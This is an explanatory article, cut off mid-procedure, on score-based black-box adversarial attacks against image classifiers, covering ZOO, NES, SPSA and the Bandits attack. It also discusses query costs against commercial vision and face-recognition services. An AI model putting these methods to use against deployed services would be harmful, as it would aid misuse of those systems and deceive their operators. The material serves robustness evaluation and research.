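# Score-based black-box attacks on neural networks: gradient estimation, carried-over priors and random localized search

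## What a score-based attack can see, change and spend

A neural network for image classification takes an image's pixel values and returns a numerical score for each class in a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In 2013, Szegedy's and Biggio's research groups independently used gradient-based optimisation to find small changes to an input that change the prediction, according to the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Szegedy's group called the altered inputs adversarial examples. For instance, a person still sees a cat in an altered photograph of one, but the network gives another class the highest score.

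Those first methods needed the network's internals, but a score-based attack doesn't. The attacker sends an image to the network, reads the scores it returns, adjusts the image and sends it again. Each image sent, together with the scores returned, is one query. Queries take time and often cost money, so researchers compare attacks under a query budget, the largest number of queries allowed for each image attacked.

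A typical target is Inception v3, which Google researchers built to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its input is 268,203 numbers (299 by 299 pixels in three colour channels), each between 0 and 1. In the usual experiment, the attacker can change each number by at most 0.05, a little under 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and can make up to 10,000 queries per image. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) ran this test on 1,000 photographs and described the budget as standard in the literature. Inception v3 dates from the mid-2010s, so results on it are better evidence about the attacks than about any classifier in use today.

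### The permitted change

Here x is the original image and x̂ is the altered one. The ε-ball around x is the set of inputs whose distance from x, in a stated norm, is at most ε. Most papers use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 is a box in which each number can move up or down by as much as 0.05, regardless of the others. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, so a big change at one pixel leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Radii in the two norms are not directly comparable. Andriushchenko and colleagues used ε = 5 for their ℓ2 tests on ImageNet, but moving all 268,203 numbers by 0.05 produces a change of ℓ2 length 26, far outside that ball. In either norm, the result must still be an image, with every value between 0 and 1.

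An untargeted attack succeeds when the network predicts any class other than the correct one. A targeted attack must produce one class the attacker chose beforehand. This is harder because, with 1,000 classes, only one of the 999 wrong answers counts. Most published comparisons concern untargeted attacks.

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, points out that the literature assumes an altered image keeps the original's true label. This is hardly controversial for a photograph when each value changes by 0.05. It would be controversial with a much larger ε, because the attacker could then cover the object that the label names.

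### From scores to a loss

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a tabby cat a score of 0.70 for "tabby" and its next-highest score, 0.25, for "Egyptian cat". The attacker alters some pixels and the scores become 0.66 and 0.29. The prediction is still "tabby", but the attacker can tell from the scores that the change helped and roughly by how much. With access to only the label, the attacker would have learned only that the attempt failed.

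The margin loss puts that progress into one number. With f(x̂, k) for the score of class k and y for the true class, it is

L(x̂, y) = f(x̂, y) − max over k ≠ y of f(x̂, k)

In the example the margin loss fell from 0.45 to 0.37. Once it drops below zero, some other class has overtaken the true one and the attack has succeeded. The attacker's task is therefore a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise L(x̂, y) over all x̂ in [0, 1]ᵈ, subject to ‖x̂ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

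Here d is the number of input values and p names the norm, 2 or ∞. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) states the same problem with an explicit budget, requiring the attacker to find such an x̂ in at most n queries. A targeted attack with target class t minimises the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. Some versions clip the loss at zero, including the one in *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks. The clipping changes little because the attacker stops at the first success.

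A score may be a probability or a logit, the raw number that the network converts into a probability. The conversion keeps the classes in the same order, so it can change the size of the margin but not its sign. When a network assigns 0.9999 to the true class, a useful change to the input may shift the logits visibly but the probability only in a late decimal place. An attacker who receives exact probabilities can mostly avoid this problem by taking logarithms, since the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. If the service rounds its scores, though, the effect of a small step can disappear.

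### Other kinds of access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and all its parameters, and so can compute the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 268,203 inputs. NIST distinguishes this from black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and divides query-based black-box attacks by the type of output the attacker receives. Score-based attackers get confidence scores or logits, while decision-based attackers, also called label-only or hard-label, get only the predicted class.

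A score-based attacker starts at or near the original image, inside the ε-ball, and lowers the margin until the prediction flips. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label and cannot measure the margin, so she needs a different procedure. She usually starts with an image that the network already misclassifies, perhaps a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original while checking that the label stays wrong. Zheng and colleagues formulate this as minimising the distance from the original with misclassification as the constraint, which reverses the roles that distance and misclassification have in a score-based attack.

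Many services return scores for only the k highest classes, which gives an attacker more information than a label alone but less than the full set of scores. An untargeted attacker can still compute the margin as long as the true class and its nearest rival both appear in the list. A targeted attacker may start with no signal if the target class ranks too low to appear. Suya and colleagues adapted full-score attacks to this setting and achieved the best results reported for it, but label-only attacks still do better. This is odd, because a top-k attacker has strictly more information than a label-only attacker and could simply ignore the scores. The most likely explanation is that few people have worked on the top-k setting, which is consistent with the survey's call for more research on it.

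A pure transfer attack sends the target no queries before the final image. The attacker crafts an adversarial example on a surrogate model, another network whose internals she knows, and relies on the target making the same mistake. However, *Back in Black* (Mahmood and colleagues, 2021) recounts that in the original version of this attack, the attacker queried the target to label the data on which she then trained her surrogate. Suya and colleagues call an attack hybrid when it uses both a surrogate and queries.

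### Projected gradient descent

Several score-based attacks imitate a white-box method, projected gradient descent (PGD), and replace only the part that they cannot compute. PGD usually works with the classification loss J, the quantity that training drives down. J is large when the network gives the true class a low probability, so the attacker wants to increase it. Starting from x₀ = x, she repeats

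xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η·sₜ)

where η is the step size, sₜ is the direction of the step, and Π is the projection, which returns any point that has left the ε-ball to the nearest point inside it. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, derive the direction from a single rule: among all vectors of length 1 in the chosen norm, take the one with the largest inner product with the gradient ∇J(xₜ, y).

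- In the ℓ∞ norm, sₜ = sign(∇J(xₜ, y)). Every coordinate moves by the full step, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The projection clips each value to within ε of the original.
- In the ℓ2 norm, sₜ = ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₂. Each coordinate moves in proportion to its slope. The projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it has grown longer.

For an input with two values and gradient (0.3, −0.001), the ℓ∞ direction is (1, −1), because the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each value separately. The ℓ2 direction is about (1, −0.003), because the ℓ2 norm limits the combined change, and changing the first value affects J far more. An attacker in the ℓ∞ setting therefore needs only the sign of each gradient component. If the margin loss replaces J, the attacker steps against the gradient instead, because the margin has to fall.

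A query returns the value of the loss at one point but not its gradient. Against Inception v3, the gradient has 268,203 unknown components and the attacker has 10,000 queries, or about one for every 27 components. The gradient also changes after each step. She can't measure every component, so she needs a method that guesses well which directions are useful. A prior is information about useful directions that the attacker has before making the next query. Exploration means using queries to learn about new directions, and exploitation means acting on directions she already believes are good.

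### Counting successes and queries

Evaluators first discard the images that the network already misclassifies. The failure rate is the share of the remaining images for which the attacker finds no adversarial example within the budget, and the success rate is the share for which the attacker finds one. Evaluators also report the average and median number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues and Andriushchenko and colleagues both average over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on difficult images can appear to need fewer queries than it does.

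Suppose an attack succeeds on four of five images, after 10, 20, 30 and 940 queries. The failure rate is 20%, and the successful attacks took 250 queries on average, with a median of 25. Counting the failed image at its full 10,000 queries would raise the average to 2,200. A similar gap between average and median occurs in practice. On Inception v3 at ℓ∞ radius 0.05, the Square Attack, a random search with square patches, needed 197 queries on average and a median of 24, because a minority of images took most of the queries.

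An attack's budget is always counted in queries rather than steps. As Fu and colleagues note, producing one new candidate image may take several queries, so an attack with a budget of 10,000 queries may complete far fewer than 10,000 steps.

Papers on defences often report robust accuracy instead of attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, whereas the success rate counts only images that it classified correctly before the attack. If a network is right on 80% of clean images and the attack fails on 5% of those, its robust accuracy is 4%. An adversarial example proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, but the network may also be vulnerable at images where this attacker, with this budget, found none. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

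### Why evaluators use these attacks

That asymmetry explains much of the demand for strong attacks. NIST describes a history in which researchers published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them. Some of the broken defences suffered from gradient masking, which makes the local gradient uninformative even though adversarial examples lie close by. An attack that doesn't use the gradient can test such defences in a different way. Croce and Hein included the Square Attack alongside gradient-based methods in AutoAttack, their suite of attacks for testing robustness. An outside auditor with an ordinary customer account also needs attacks that rely only on queries, because she has no access to the parameters.

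There is less evidence that criminals work this way. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of these methods resembled iterative optimisation. The study covered only one detector, and an attacker who probes a service patiently may leave no trace among such samples. On this evidence, though, score-based attacks are better established as measurement tools than as a criminal technique.

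### Services that return scores

The setting is realistic for the many commercial services that return scores. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that computer-vision services often expose the scores of their top classes. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) tested five face-recognition providers (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram) that returned a confidence score for each pair of faces. *Flux-Guard* (2026) presents a method for shielding portraits from face recognition and measures how well it works using confidence scores from Face++ and Aliyun.

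General image labelling fits the textbook setting less well. According to Amazon's documentation, AWS's *DetectLabels* returns a confidence for each label, with at most 1,000 labels and a default cut-off of 55% that the caller can change. Google Cloud returns a score between 0 and 1 for each label, and ten labels unless the caller asks for a different number. These scores are not shares of one total. In Amazon's example, a photograph of a tulip receives the labels "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each at 99.0562. Subtracting the highest rival score from the true class's score means little when several labels are correct, so an attacker has to choose another objective. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports attacks on Google Cloud Vision and AWS Rekognition that consistently lowered the confidence of the correct class, sometimes to zero. Except where the score reached zero, this is a weaker result than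 changing the predicted class on ImageNet. According to *How stealthy is stealthy?*, routine image compression can also significantly weaken adversarial examples before they reach the model.

Query limits constrain attacks on commercial services more than attacks in the laboratory. Suya and colleagues cite an exception, a model that runs encrypted on the attacker's own hardware and can be queried without limit. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists rate limits of 20 transactions a minute on the free tier of Azure Face, 10 a second by default on its paid tiers, and roughly 3 a second on the basic commercial plan of Face++. At those rates, 10,000 queries for a single image take more than eight hours, 17 minutes and 56 minutes respectively. Repeating the usual experiment at 10 queries a second, with 1,000 images that each used all 10,000 queries,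 would take eleven and a half days. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested a label-only attack on four commercial labelling services but compared it there with only one rival, because the calls were too expensive.

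## Estimating the gradient from scores

A PGD attacker who lacks the network's parameters can't compute the gradient directly, but she can estimate it from the scores. She can raise one pixel value slightly and use the resulting change in the loss to estimate the slope at that pixel. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) presents gradient estimation and random search as the two common approaches to score-based attacks.

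### Finite differences

In this section L(x) is the margin loss at image x, with the true class fixed, and g is its gradient. A direction v is a vector with one entry for each input value. The slope of the loss along v equals the inner product ⟨g, v⟩, and two queries are enough to approximate it:

⟨g, v⟩ ≈ [L(x + hv) − L(x)] / h

This is a forward difference. The probe size h sets how far the attacker moves along v before she measures again. If v has a 1 at a single input value and 0 everywhere else, the slope is one component of the gradient, so she can obtain the whole gradient by probing every input value in turn. All the probes share the query at x, so a network with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. Ilyas and colleagues calculate in *Prior Convictions* that this makes 268,204 queries for Inception v3. PGD needs a new gradient after every step, so the attacker needs that many queries for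 each step.

A central difference probes on both sides of x:

⟨g, v⟩ ≈ [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / (2h)

A central difference takes two queries per direction but is more accurate when the loss curves. When the attacker moves a distance h along v, the loss changes by h⟨g, v⟩, plus a curvature term proportional to h², plus smaller terms. The curvature term is the same on both sides of x, so subtracting one loss from the other removes it. As h shrinks, the error of a forward difference falls in proportion to h and that of a central difference in proportion to h².

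A very small probe magnifies rounding error in the scores. If a service rounds its probabilities to four decimal places, each probability can be off by 0.00005 and each margin by 0.0001, so a central difference can be off by 0.0001/h. With h = 0.01 the error is at most 0.01. With h = 0.0001 it can reach 1, which would obscure the slope at most pixels, since the margin between two probabilities ranges only from −1 to 1. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off for zeroth-order optimisation in general, which uses only the values of a function. The estimate improves as the probe shrinks, until noise dominates the difference.

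### ZOO: one input value at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses central differences but doesn't estimate the full gradient before each update. In each iteration the attacker picks 128 input values at random, measures the slope at each with h = 0.0001, and updates only those values. Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of past slopes, sets the size of each update. One extra query at x also lets the attacker estimate the curvature. Chen and colleagues tried a form of Newton's method that uses these estimates, but Adam was faster.

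The attacker in ZOO has no fixed ε-ball. She minimises

‖x̂ − x‖₂² + c·L(x̂)

where the constant c sets how much extra change she will accept for a given fall in the loss. Chen and colleagues computed the margin from log-probabilities, a choice they considered essential, and clipped it at zero.

Even in batches of 128, there are too many input values to cover. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for a small pattern of changes, 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and used interpolation to enlarge it to the full 299 by 299. This cuts the unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. For difficult images they expanded the search to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, and probed more often in regions where the pattern had already changed a lot.

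Chen and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 150 images, with at most 1,500 iterations each, and succeeded on 88.9%. A strong white-box attack succeeded on all of them with changes about a third as long. An attack that used all 1,500 iterations needed 384,000 queries (128 slopes per iteration, two queries per slope), or 38 times the usual budget. They also tried a deliberately hard targeted attack, which was to get an image of a bagel classified as a "grand piano". It first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and failed without the gradual enlargement.

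ZOO showed that an attack using only scores could be nearly as strong as a white-box one, but it needed more queries than most services would allow. Its probes can also be lost when the image is saved. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart on the scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.0001, a fortieth of that gap, would be rounded away.

### NES: all input values at once

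In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) changed every input value in every query. They adapted natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without derivatives. Roughly, the attacker adds random noise to the image, checks whether the loss rises or falls, and moves the image towards the noise patterns that lowered the loss.

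The formula comes from replacing the loss with its average over a cloud of noisy images around x. Let u be a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The average loss is E[L(x + hu)], and its gradient with respect to x is

E[L(x + hu)·u] / h

The formula contains no derivative of L. Moving x moves the centre of the cloud, so one can differentiate the Gaussian density instead of the loss. The derivative of the log-density with respect to its centre is u/h. The attacker can then estimate the expectation from a sample of noisy images. This gives an estimate of the gradient of a blurred version of L rather than of L itself, and h sets the width of the blur.

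With single samples this would be very inaccurate. Suppose the loss at x is 5 and a probe raises it to 5.001. The estimator gives that noise pattern a weight of 5.001, nearly all of which has nothing to do with the slope. Ilyas and colleagues therefore drew the noise in opposite pairs, known as antithetic pairs, querying x − hu whenever they queried x + hu. With k pairs the estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2hk) · Σᵢ [L(x + huᵢ) − L(x − huᵢ)]·uᵢ

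The 5 now cancels. Each term is a central difference along a random direction, multiplied by that direction.

The main experiment used h = 0.001 and 50 queries (25 pairs) for each estimate. Each estimate was followed by an ℓ∞ PGD step of 0.01 using the signs of ĝ, inside a ball of radius 0.05. The targeted attacks used 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class. They succeeded on 99.2% of the images against Inception v3, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. Each image was allowed up to a million queries, so the 99.2% is not comparable with success rates at a budget of 10,000, which the median attack would have exceeded.

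Ilyas and colleagues say their NES attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. ZOO's successful targeted attack on an image of a bagel is consistent with this, since it took about 340 times as many queries as the median NES attack. However, Chen and colleagues chose the bagel because it was difficult. The two attacks also limit the change to the image in different norms, so Ilyas and colleagues did not compare them directly.

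The same paper shows roughly how much harder the attack becomes when the attacker sees fewer scores. When she saw only the top class and its probability, the success rate was 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. With only the top label, she succeeded on 90% of a smaller set of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. In both cases she started from an image of the target class and worked back towards the original. With this method Ilyas and colleagues got Google Cloud Vision to label a photograph of skiers as "dog".

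### SPSA, ZO-signSGD and later variants

Several other attacks keep the NES estimator and change a detail. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a 1992 method in which each entry of u is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The original SPSA formula divides by the entries of u instead of multiplying by them. With Gaussian entries, dividing by values close to zero would badly distort the estimate, but dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying by it.

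Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and ZOO, and believed that the choice among such optimisers mattered little. They wanted to expose weak defences, so any adversarial example counted, however many queries it took. They pointed out that the exact gradient used in white-box attacks describes only an infinitesimally small neighbourhood, while a probe measures how the loss changes over a finite distance. This difference matters more for their purpose than the choice of optimiser.

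ZO-signSGD updates the image using only the signs of the estimated gradient's components. Liu and colleagues explain that this reduces the effect of errors in individual components. NES already does the same in the ℓ∞ setting, so the two methods are nearly the same there. *Sign-OPT* (2019) describes a slightly different version of ZO-signSGD that takes the signs for each probe separately and then adds them up, so that one very large difference can't dominate. ZO-NGD (2020), which Mahmood and colleagues cover in their survey, averages forward differences along random directions. It then uses the same queries to estimate how sensitive the network's probabilities are to each change, and rescales the step accordingly.

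*Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) reports that R-AdaZO, an optimiser with a new update rule, needed about 2,900 iterations to attack an image of a handwritten digit, compared with about 15,500 for an older adaptive method. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single image with only 784 input values.

### How close the estimate comes to the gradient

Cosine similarity is a natural measure of a gradient estimate's quality, because PGD uses only the estimate's direction. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the probes return exact slopes, an estimate from k random directions in d dimensions has a cosine similarity of about √(k/d) with the true gradient.

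If each random direction uᵢ has length 1, the slope along it is sᵢ = ⟨g, uᵢ⟩, where g is the gradient. The estimate of g is ĝ = Σ sᵢuᵢ, up to a constant factor.

1. Two random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.002. One can therefore treat the k directions as exactly perpendicular.
2. In that case ‖ĝ‖² = Σ sᵢ², by Pythagoras. The inner product ⟨ĝ, g⟩ is also Σ sᵢ², because each term sᵢuᵢ contributes sᵢ⟨uᵢ, g⟩ = sᵢ².
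3. The cosine similarity is ⟨ĝ, g⟩ / (‖ĝ‖·‖g‖), which simplifies to √(Σ sᵢ²) / ‖g‖.
4. Along any complete set of d perpendicular directions, the squared slopes add up to ‖g‖². A random direction is no better or worse on average than any other, so each sᵢ² averages ‖g‖²/d, and k of them add up to about k‖g‖²/d.

Substituting the last result into the third step gives √(k/d).

With 100 queries against Inception v3, whose input has 268,203 dimensions, an attacker can test 50 directions in antithetic pairs. The cosine between the estimate and the gradient is then about √(50/268,203) ≈ 0.014, which corresponds to an angle of 89.2 degrees. Doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries. Reaching 0.1 would take about 2,700 directions, which would use more than half of a 10,000-query budget on a single step.

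Liu and colleagues give an equivalent result for squared error, which grows in proportion to d/k. With 50 directions, the average squared error of the unscaled NES estimate is more than 5,000 times the squared length of the gradient. Most of this error comes from the estimate being far too long, which doesn't matter for PGD because it discards the length.

The derivation requires only that the directions be perpendicular and chosen without regard to the gradient, so it also applies to changing randomly chosen input values one at a time. By this measure, NES is no better than probing single pixels at random.

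### Why so poor an estimate can work

An estimate at 89.2 degrees to the gradient can still be useful. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES against Inception v3 with 100 queries per ℓ∞ step and a budget of 10,000 queries. It failed on only 22.2% of images, and the successful attacks took 1,735 queries on average, or about 17 steps.

They also measured how much error a single step can tolerate. They used the true gradient's signs for a randomly chosen share of the input values, set the remaining signs at random, and moved every value by 0.05 in the direction of its sign. With 20% of the signs taken from the true gradient, this step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 random ImageNet images. About 60% of all the signs were correct in that case, because half of the random ones were right by chance.

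A simplified case shows why the random signs do so little harm. Suppose every component of the gradient has size 1, and measure a step's effect as the number of right signs minus the number of wrong ones. A perfect step scores 268,203. A random step scores about 518 above or below zero (the square root of 268,203), because the right and wrong signs nearly cancel. Setting 20% of the signs correctly adds about 53,600, and the remaining random signs barely change the total. If the loss is roughly linear over the step, most images in the experiment needed at most a fifth of the effect of a perfect step.

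This only partly explains NES, whose estimates are much worse than those in the experiment. In the simplified case, an estimate from 50 random directions gets about 50.5% of the signs right and scores about 2,900. That is well above chance but only about 1% of a perfect step, so NES needs many steps. The errors at different steps are unrelated and partly cancel, while the small correct part accumulates as long as the gradient changes slowly. A hundred steps use 5,000 directions, and if the gradient stayed the same, their combined estimate would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the true gradient. The real gain is smaller because the gradient changes and the projection removes movement beyond the edge of the ε-ball.

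By the same arithmetic, NES does better than probing single pixels under the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker who measures 50 components exactly and moves only those values scores 50, while NES scores 2,900 with the same number of queries. The ℓ∞ norm limits each value separately, so she can move all of them by the full allowance, and NES gives her a slightly better than random sign for each. Under the ℓ2 norm, moving more values leaves less of the allowance for each, and the two approaches are equally good on average.

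### The argument that NES is nearly optimal

With accuracy this low, one would expect a better estimator to exist. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues argue that none does so long as the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. The argument has four premises:

1. A good estimate has a large inner product with the true gradient. The task is to choose a vector ĝ of length 1 that makes the expected value of ⟨ĝ, g⟩ as large as possible with a limited number of queries.
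2. Each finite difference gives one linear equation about g. With the k directions as the rows of a matrix A and the measured slopes in a vector s, the equations are Ag = s. There are far fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many vectors satisfy them.
3. If the gradient is arbitrary and unknown, the best choice is the shortest vector that satisfies the equations. This is the minimum-norm least-squares solution, ĝ_LS = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹s.
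4. NES gives almost the same answer. In this notation its estimate is ĝ_NES = Aᵀs, which leaves out only the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹.

If all four hold, an attacker can't do much better than NES by processing the same measurements more cleverly.

The paper supports the third premise with two theorems, but neither fully establishes it. The first is that least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator when the measurements contain Gaussian noise. Its proof inverts a d × d matrix whose rank is at most k, which is impossible when k is smaller than d. Ilyas and colleagues apply this result to the case k = d, but in an attack k is much smaller than d. The second theorem, which they take from earlier work, covers that case but compares least squares only with other estimators that fit every measurement exactly.

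A simpler symmetry argument closes the gap. It assumes that, before the first query, the gradient g is equally likely to point in any direction. The measurements determine the part of g in the space spanned by the k probe directions but give no information about the direction of the rest. The rest is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so guessing at it adds nothing to the expected inner product. Because the estimate has a fixed length, a guess would also shrink the known part. The attacker's best estimate is therefore the known part alone, scaled to length 1, and least squares returns exactly that direction. Under this assumption, √(k/d) is also an upper limit on the average cosine similarity that any choice of k slopes can achieve.

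The paper's support for the fourth premise is weaker still. For k = 100 and d = 300,000, about the size of an ImageNet input, Ilyas and colleagues state the bound

⟨ĝ_LS, g⟩ − ⟨ĝ_NES, g⟩ ≤ (5/4)·‖g‖²

The left-hand side can never be that large. ĝ_LS is the projection of g onto the space of the probe directions, so the first inner product is at most ‖g‖². The second equals ‖s‖², which can't be negative. Their difference is therefore at most ‖g‖², and the bound holds whether or not NES resembles least squares. (The general formula in the paper's appendix, with natural logarithms, gives at least 2.5 for these values, which is looser still.) For a fixed number of probes, the bound gets looser relative to the inner products as d grows, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d while they shrink in proportion to 1/d. At k = 100 and d = 300,000, each inner product is only about ‖g‖²/3,000.

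The premise still holds, because the NES and least-squares estimates are nearly equal. They differ only by the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹, where AAᵀ is the matrix of inner products between the probe directions. If the directions were perpendicular and had length 1, AAᵀ would be the identity matrix and the estimates would be equal. For random Gaussian directions scaled to length 1 on average, a standard result on random matrices puts the eigenvalues of AAᵀ between about (1 − √(k/d))² and (1 + √(k/d))². With k = 100 directions in d = 300,000 dimensions, that range is 0.964 to 1.037, so the estimates' inner products with the true gradient differ by about 4% or less. Most of that 4% is a difference in length, so their cosine similarities with the gradient differ by less than 0.1%. Replacing NES with exact least squares would therefore give an attacker no noticeable improvement.

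NES falls short of the optimum in one respect. The theorem is stated in terms of the number of slopes measured, and an antithetic pair uses two queries to measure each one. Forward differences would get 99 slopes from 100 queries and raise the cosine similarity from 0.014 to 0.019. But antithetic pairs remove the curvature error, which the theorem ignores because it treats every slope as exact. The theorem also covers only a single estimate, so it doesn't determine how many queries to use per step. Ilyas and colleagues chose that number for NES by trial and error, using 100 queries per step in the ℓ∞ norm and 10 in the ℓ2 norm.

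### Two premises an attacker can drop

Even with these qualifications, an attacker who starts each estimate with no knowledge of the gradient can't improve much on NES. But knowledge of the gradient's structure can reduce the number of unknowns. ZOO already relies on this with its small pattern of changes, which has 3,072 dimensions. If the gradient lay entirely within those dimensions, 50 directions would give a cosine similarity of about 0.13 instead of 0.014.

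The attacker still has to find structure that the gradient actually has. Ilyas and colleagues first checked whether a few large components account for most of the gradient, which would have let them use compressive sensing, a set of methods for recovering such signals from few measurements. They examined gradients for 5,000 ImageNet images as pixel values, wavelets and principal components, but the gradient was not concentrated enough to help in any of the three. They had more success with two other regularities, the similarity of gradients at successive steps and at neighbouring pixels, and built the Bandits attack on them.

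The attacker can also do without a gradient estimate. Her goal is to lower the margin, and she can check with a single query whether a proposed change does so. She can then keep the changes that work and discard the others, as random search does. The √(k/d) ceiling on the accuracy of a gradient estimate doesn't limit how often a well-chosen change will succeed.

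## Reusing earlier estimates and neighbouring pixels: the Bandits attack

An NES attacker discards each gradient estimate after one step. In the Bandits attack, she keeps the estimate and corrects it slightly at every step. She also gives neighbouring pixels the same value in the estimate, which leaves fewer unknowns. Ilyas and colleagues first computed the true gradients of real networks to see whether they are similar from one step to the next and between neighbouring pixels, as the attack assumes.

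### The time-dependent prior

In this section gₜ is the gradient of the classification loss J at xₜ, the image after t steps. The time-dependent prior is the assumption that gₜ₊₁ points in nearly the same direction as gₜ. To test it, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images and measured the cosine similarity between the true gradients at successive steps. It was typically about 0.9, an angle of 26 degrees, compared with about 0.002 for two random directions. Successive gradients stayed correlated with longer steps, up to an ℓ2 length of 4. An ℓ∞ step that moves every value by 0.01 has an ℓ2 length of 5.2 before clipping, a little longer than the steps they tested.

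The figure of 0.9 is the cosine similarity between true gradients at successive steps, which the attacker never sees. She can carry forward only her own estimate, whose cosine similarity with the gradient may be 0.01. After a step that turns the gradient by 26 degrees, that similarity falls on average to 0.009. The prior helps because it lets her add up measurements from many steps.

### The data-dependent prior and tiling

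The data-dependent prior is based on the tendency of nearby pixels in an image to have similar values. Ilyas and colleagues expected nearby components of the gradient to be similar too. To test this, they took the gradients for 5,000 random ImageNet images, divided each into square tiles, and replaced every component with the average over its tile, keeping the three colours separate. The cosine similarity between the averaged and original gradients stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

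Averaging a gradient over tiles projects it onto the patterns that are constant within each tile, so the cosine similarity c between the tiled gradient and the original is the ratio of the tiled gradient's length to the original's. If neighbouring components were unrelated, averaging over tiles k pixels wide would keep about 1/k² of the squared length, and c would be about 1/k, or 0.17 for tiles 6 pixels wide. Tiling gives the attacker an advantage only to the extent that c exceeds this baseline.

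The Bandits attack uses tiles of this width. An Inception v3 image is 299 pixels wide, so 50 tiles cover each side, and the three colour channels bring the total to 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 unknowns instead of 268,203. An estimate from 50 random tiled directions has a cosine similarity of about √(50/7,500) ≈ 0.082 with the tiled gradient, and so about 0.082c with the true gradient. Without tiles, the similarity with the true gradient is about 0.014. If c were 0.5, tiling would triple the accuracy of the estimate.

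With tiling, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient can't exceed c, however many queries the attacker makes. In ZOO she can raise this limit by enlarging the pattern during the attack, but in Bandits the tile size is fixed. At 10,000 queries the limit is worth accepting, because tiling gives her more than one query for each unknown.

### Bandit optimisation

The attack takes its name from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler who plays one machine learns what that machine pays but not what the others would have paid. In bandit convex optimisation, the player chooses a point v from a continuous set K instead of choosing a machine. In round t she pays a loss ℓₜ(vₜ) and learns only that number. The loss function itself stays hidden and may change before the next round. Her regret after T rounds is

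Σ ℓₜ(vₜ) − min over v in K of Σ ℓₜ(v)

which is the extra loss she paid compared with the best single point, chosen with hindsight.

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2008), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, showed that the player can run gradient descent in this game without seeing a gradient. She makes a rough estimate of the gradient from the loss at one random point near her current choice. After n rounds her regret is at most of order n^(5/6), against √n for a player who sees the whole loss function after each round. Under these bounds, she needs a million times as many rounds to cut her average regret to a tenth, compared with 100 times as many for a player who sees the whole function. Elad Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), extends the idea to any method that needs only gradients, replacing them with random estimates that are approximately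 right on average.

Ilyas and colleagues treat gradient estimation as a case of this game. The player chooses a vector v, her current guess at the gradient's direction. The loss is −⟨gₜ, v⟩, which is lowest when v points along the gradient, and she can measure it with finite differences. She carries v, which they call the latent vector, from round to round, and it holds what she has learned so far.

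The bandit framework gives the attack its design but no useful guarantee. Ilyas and colleagues prove no regret bound for the attack. *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity* (Wang, Barik and Tan, 2026) lists a worst-case regret bound of order √(dT) for methods that see two loss values per round, where d is the number of unknowns and T is the number of rounds. With 268,203 unknowns and 5,000 rounds, √(dT) is about 36,600, or 7.3 per round. If every loss lies between −1 and 1, regret can't exceed 2 per round anyway. Tiling lowers the 7.3 to 1.2, so whether the bound is informative then depends on the constant factors it omits.

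### One step of the attack

The attacker starts with v = 0 and x equal to the original image. She then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction u of length about 1, with independent normal entries.
2. Form two variants of the latent vector, q₁ = v + δu and q₂ = v − δu.
3. Query the images x + hq₁ and x + hq₂, and compute J from the scores.
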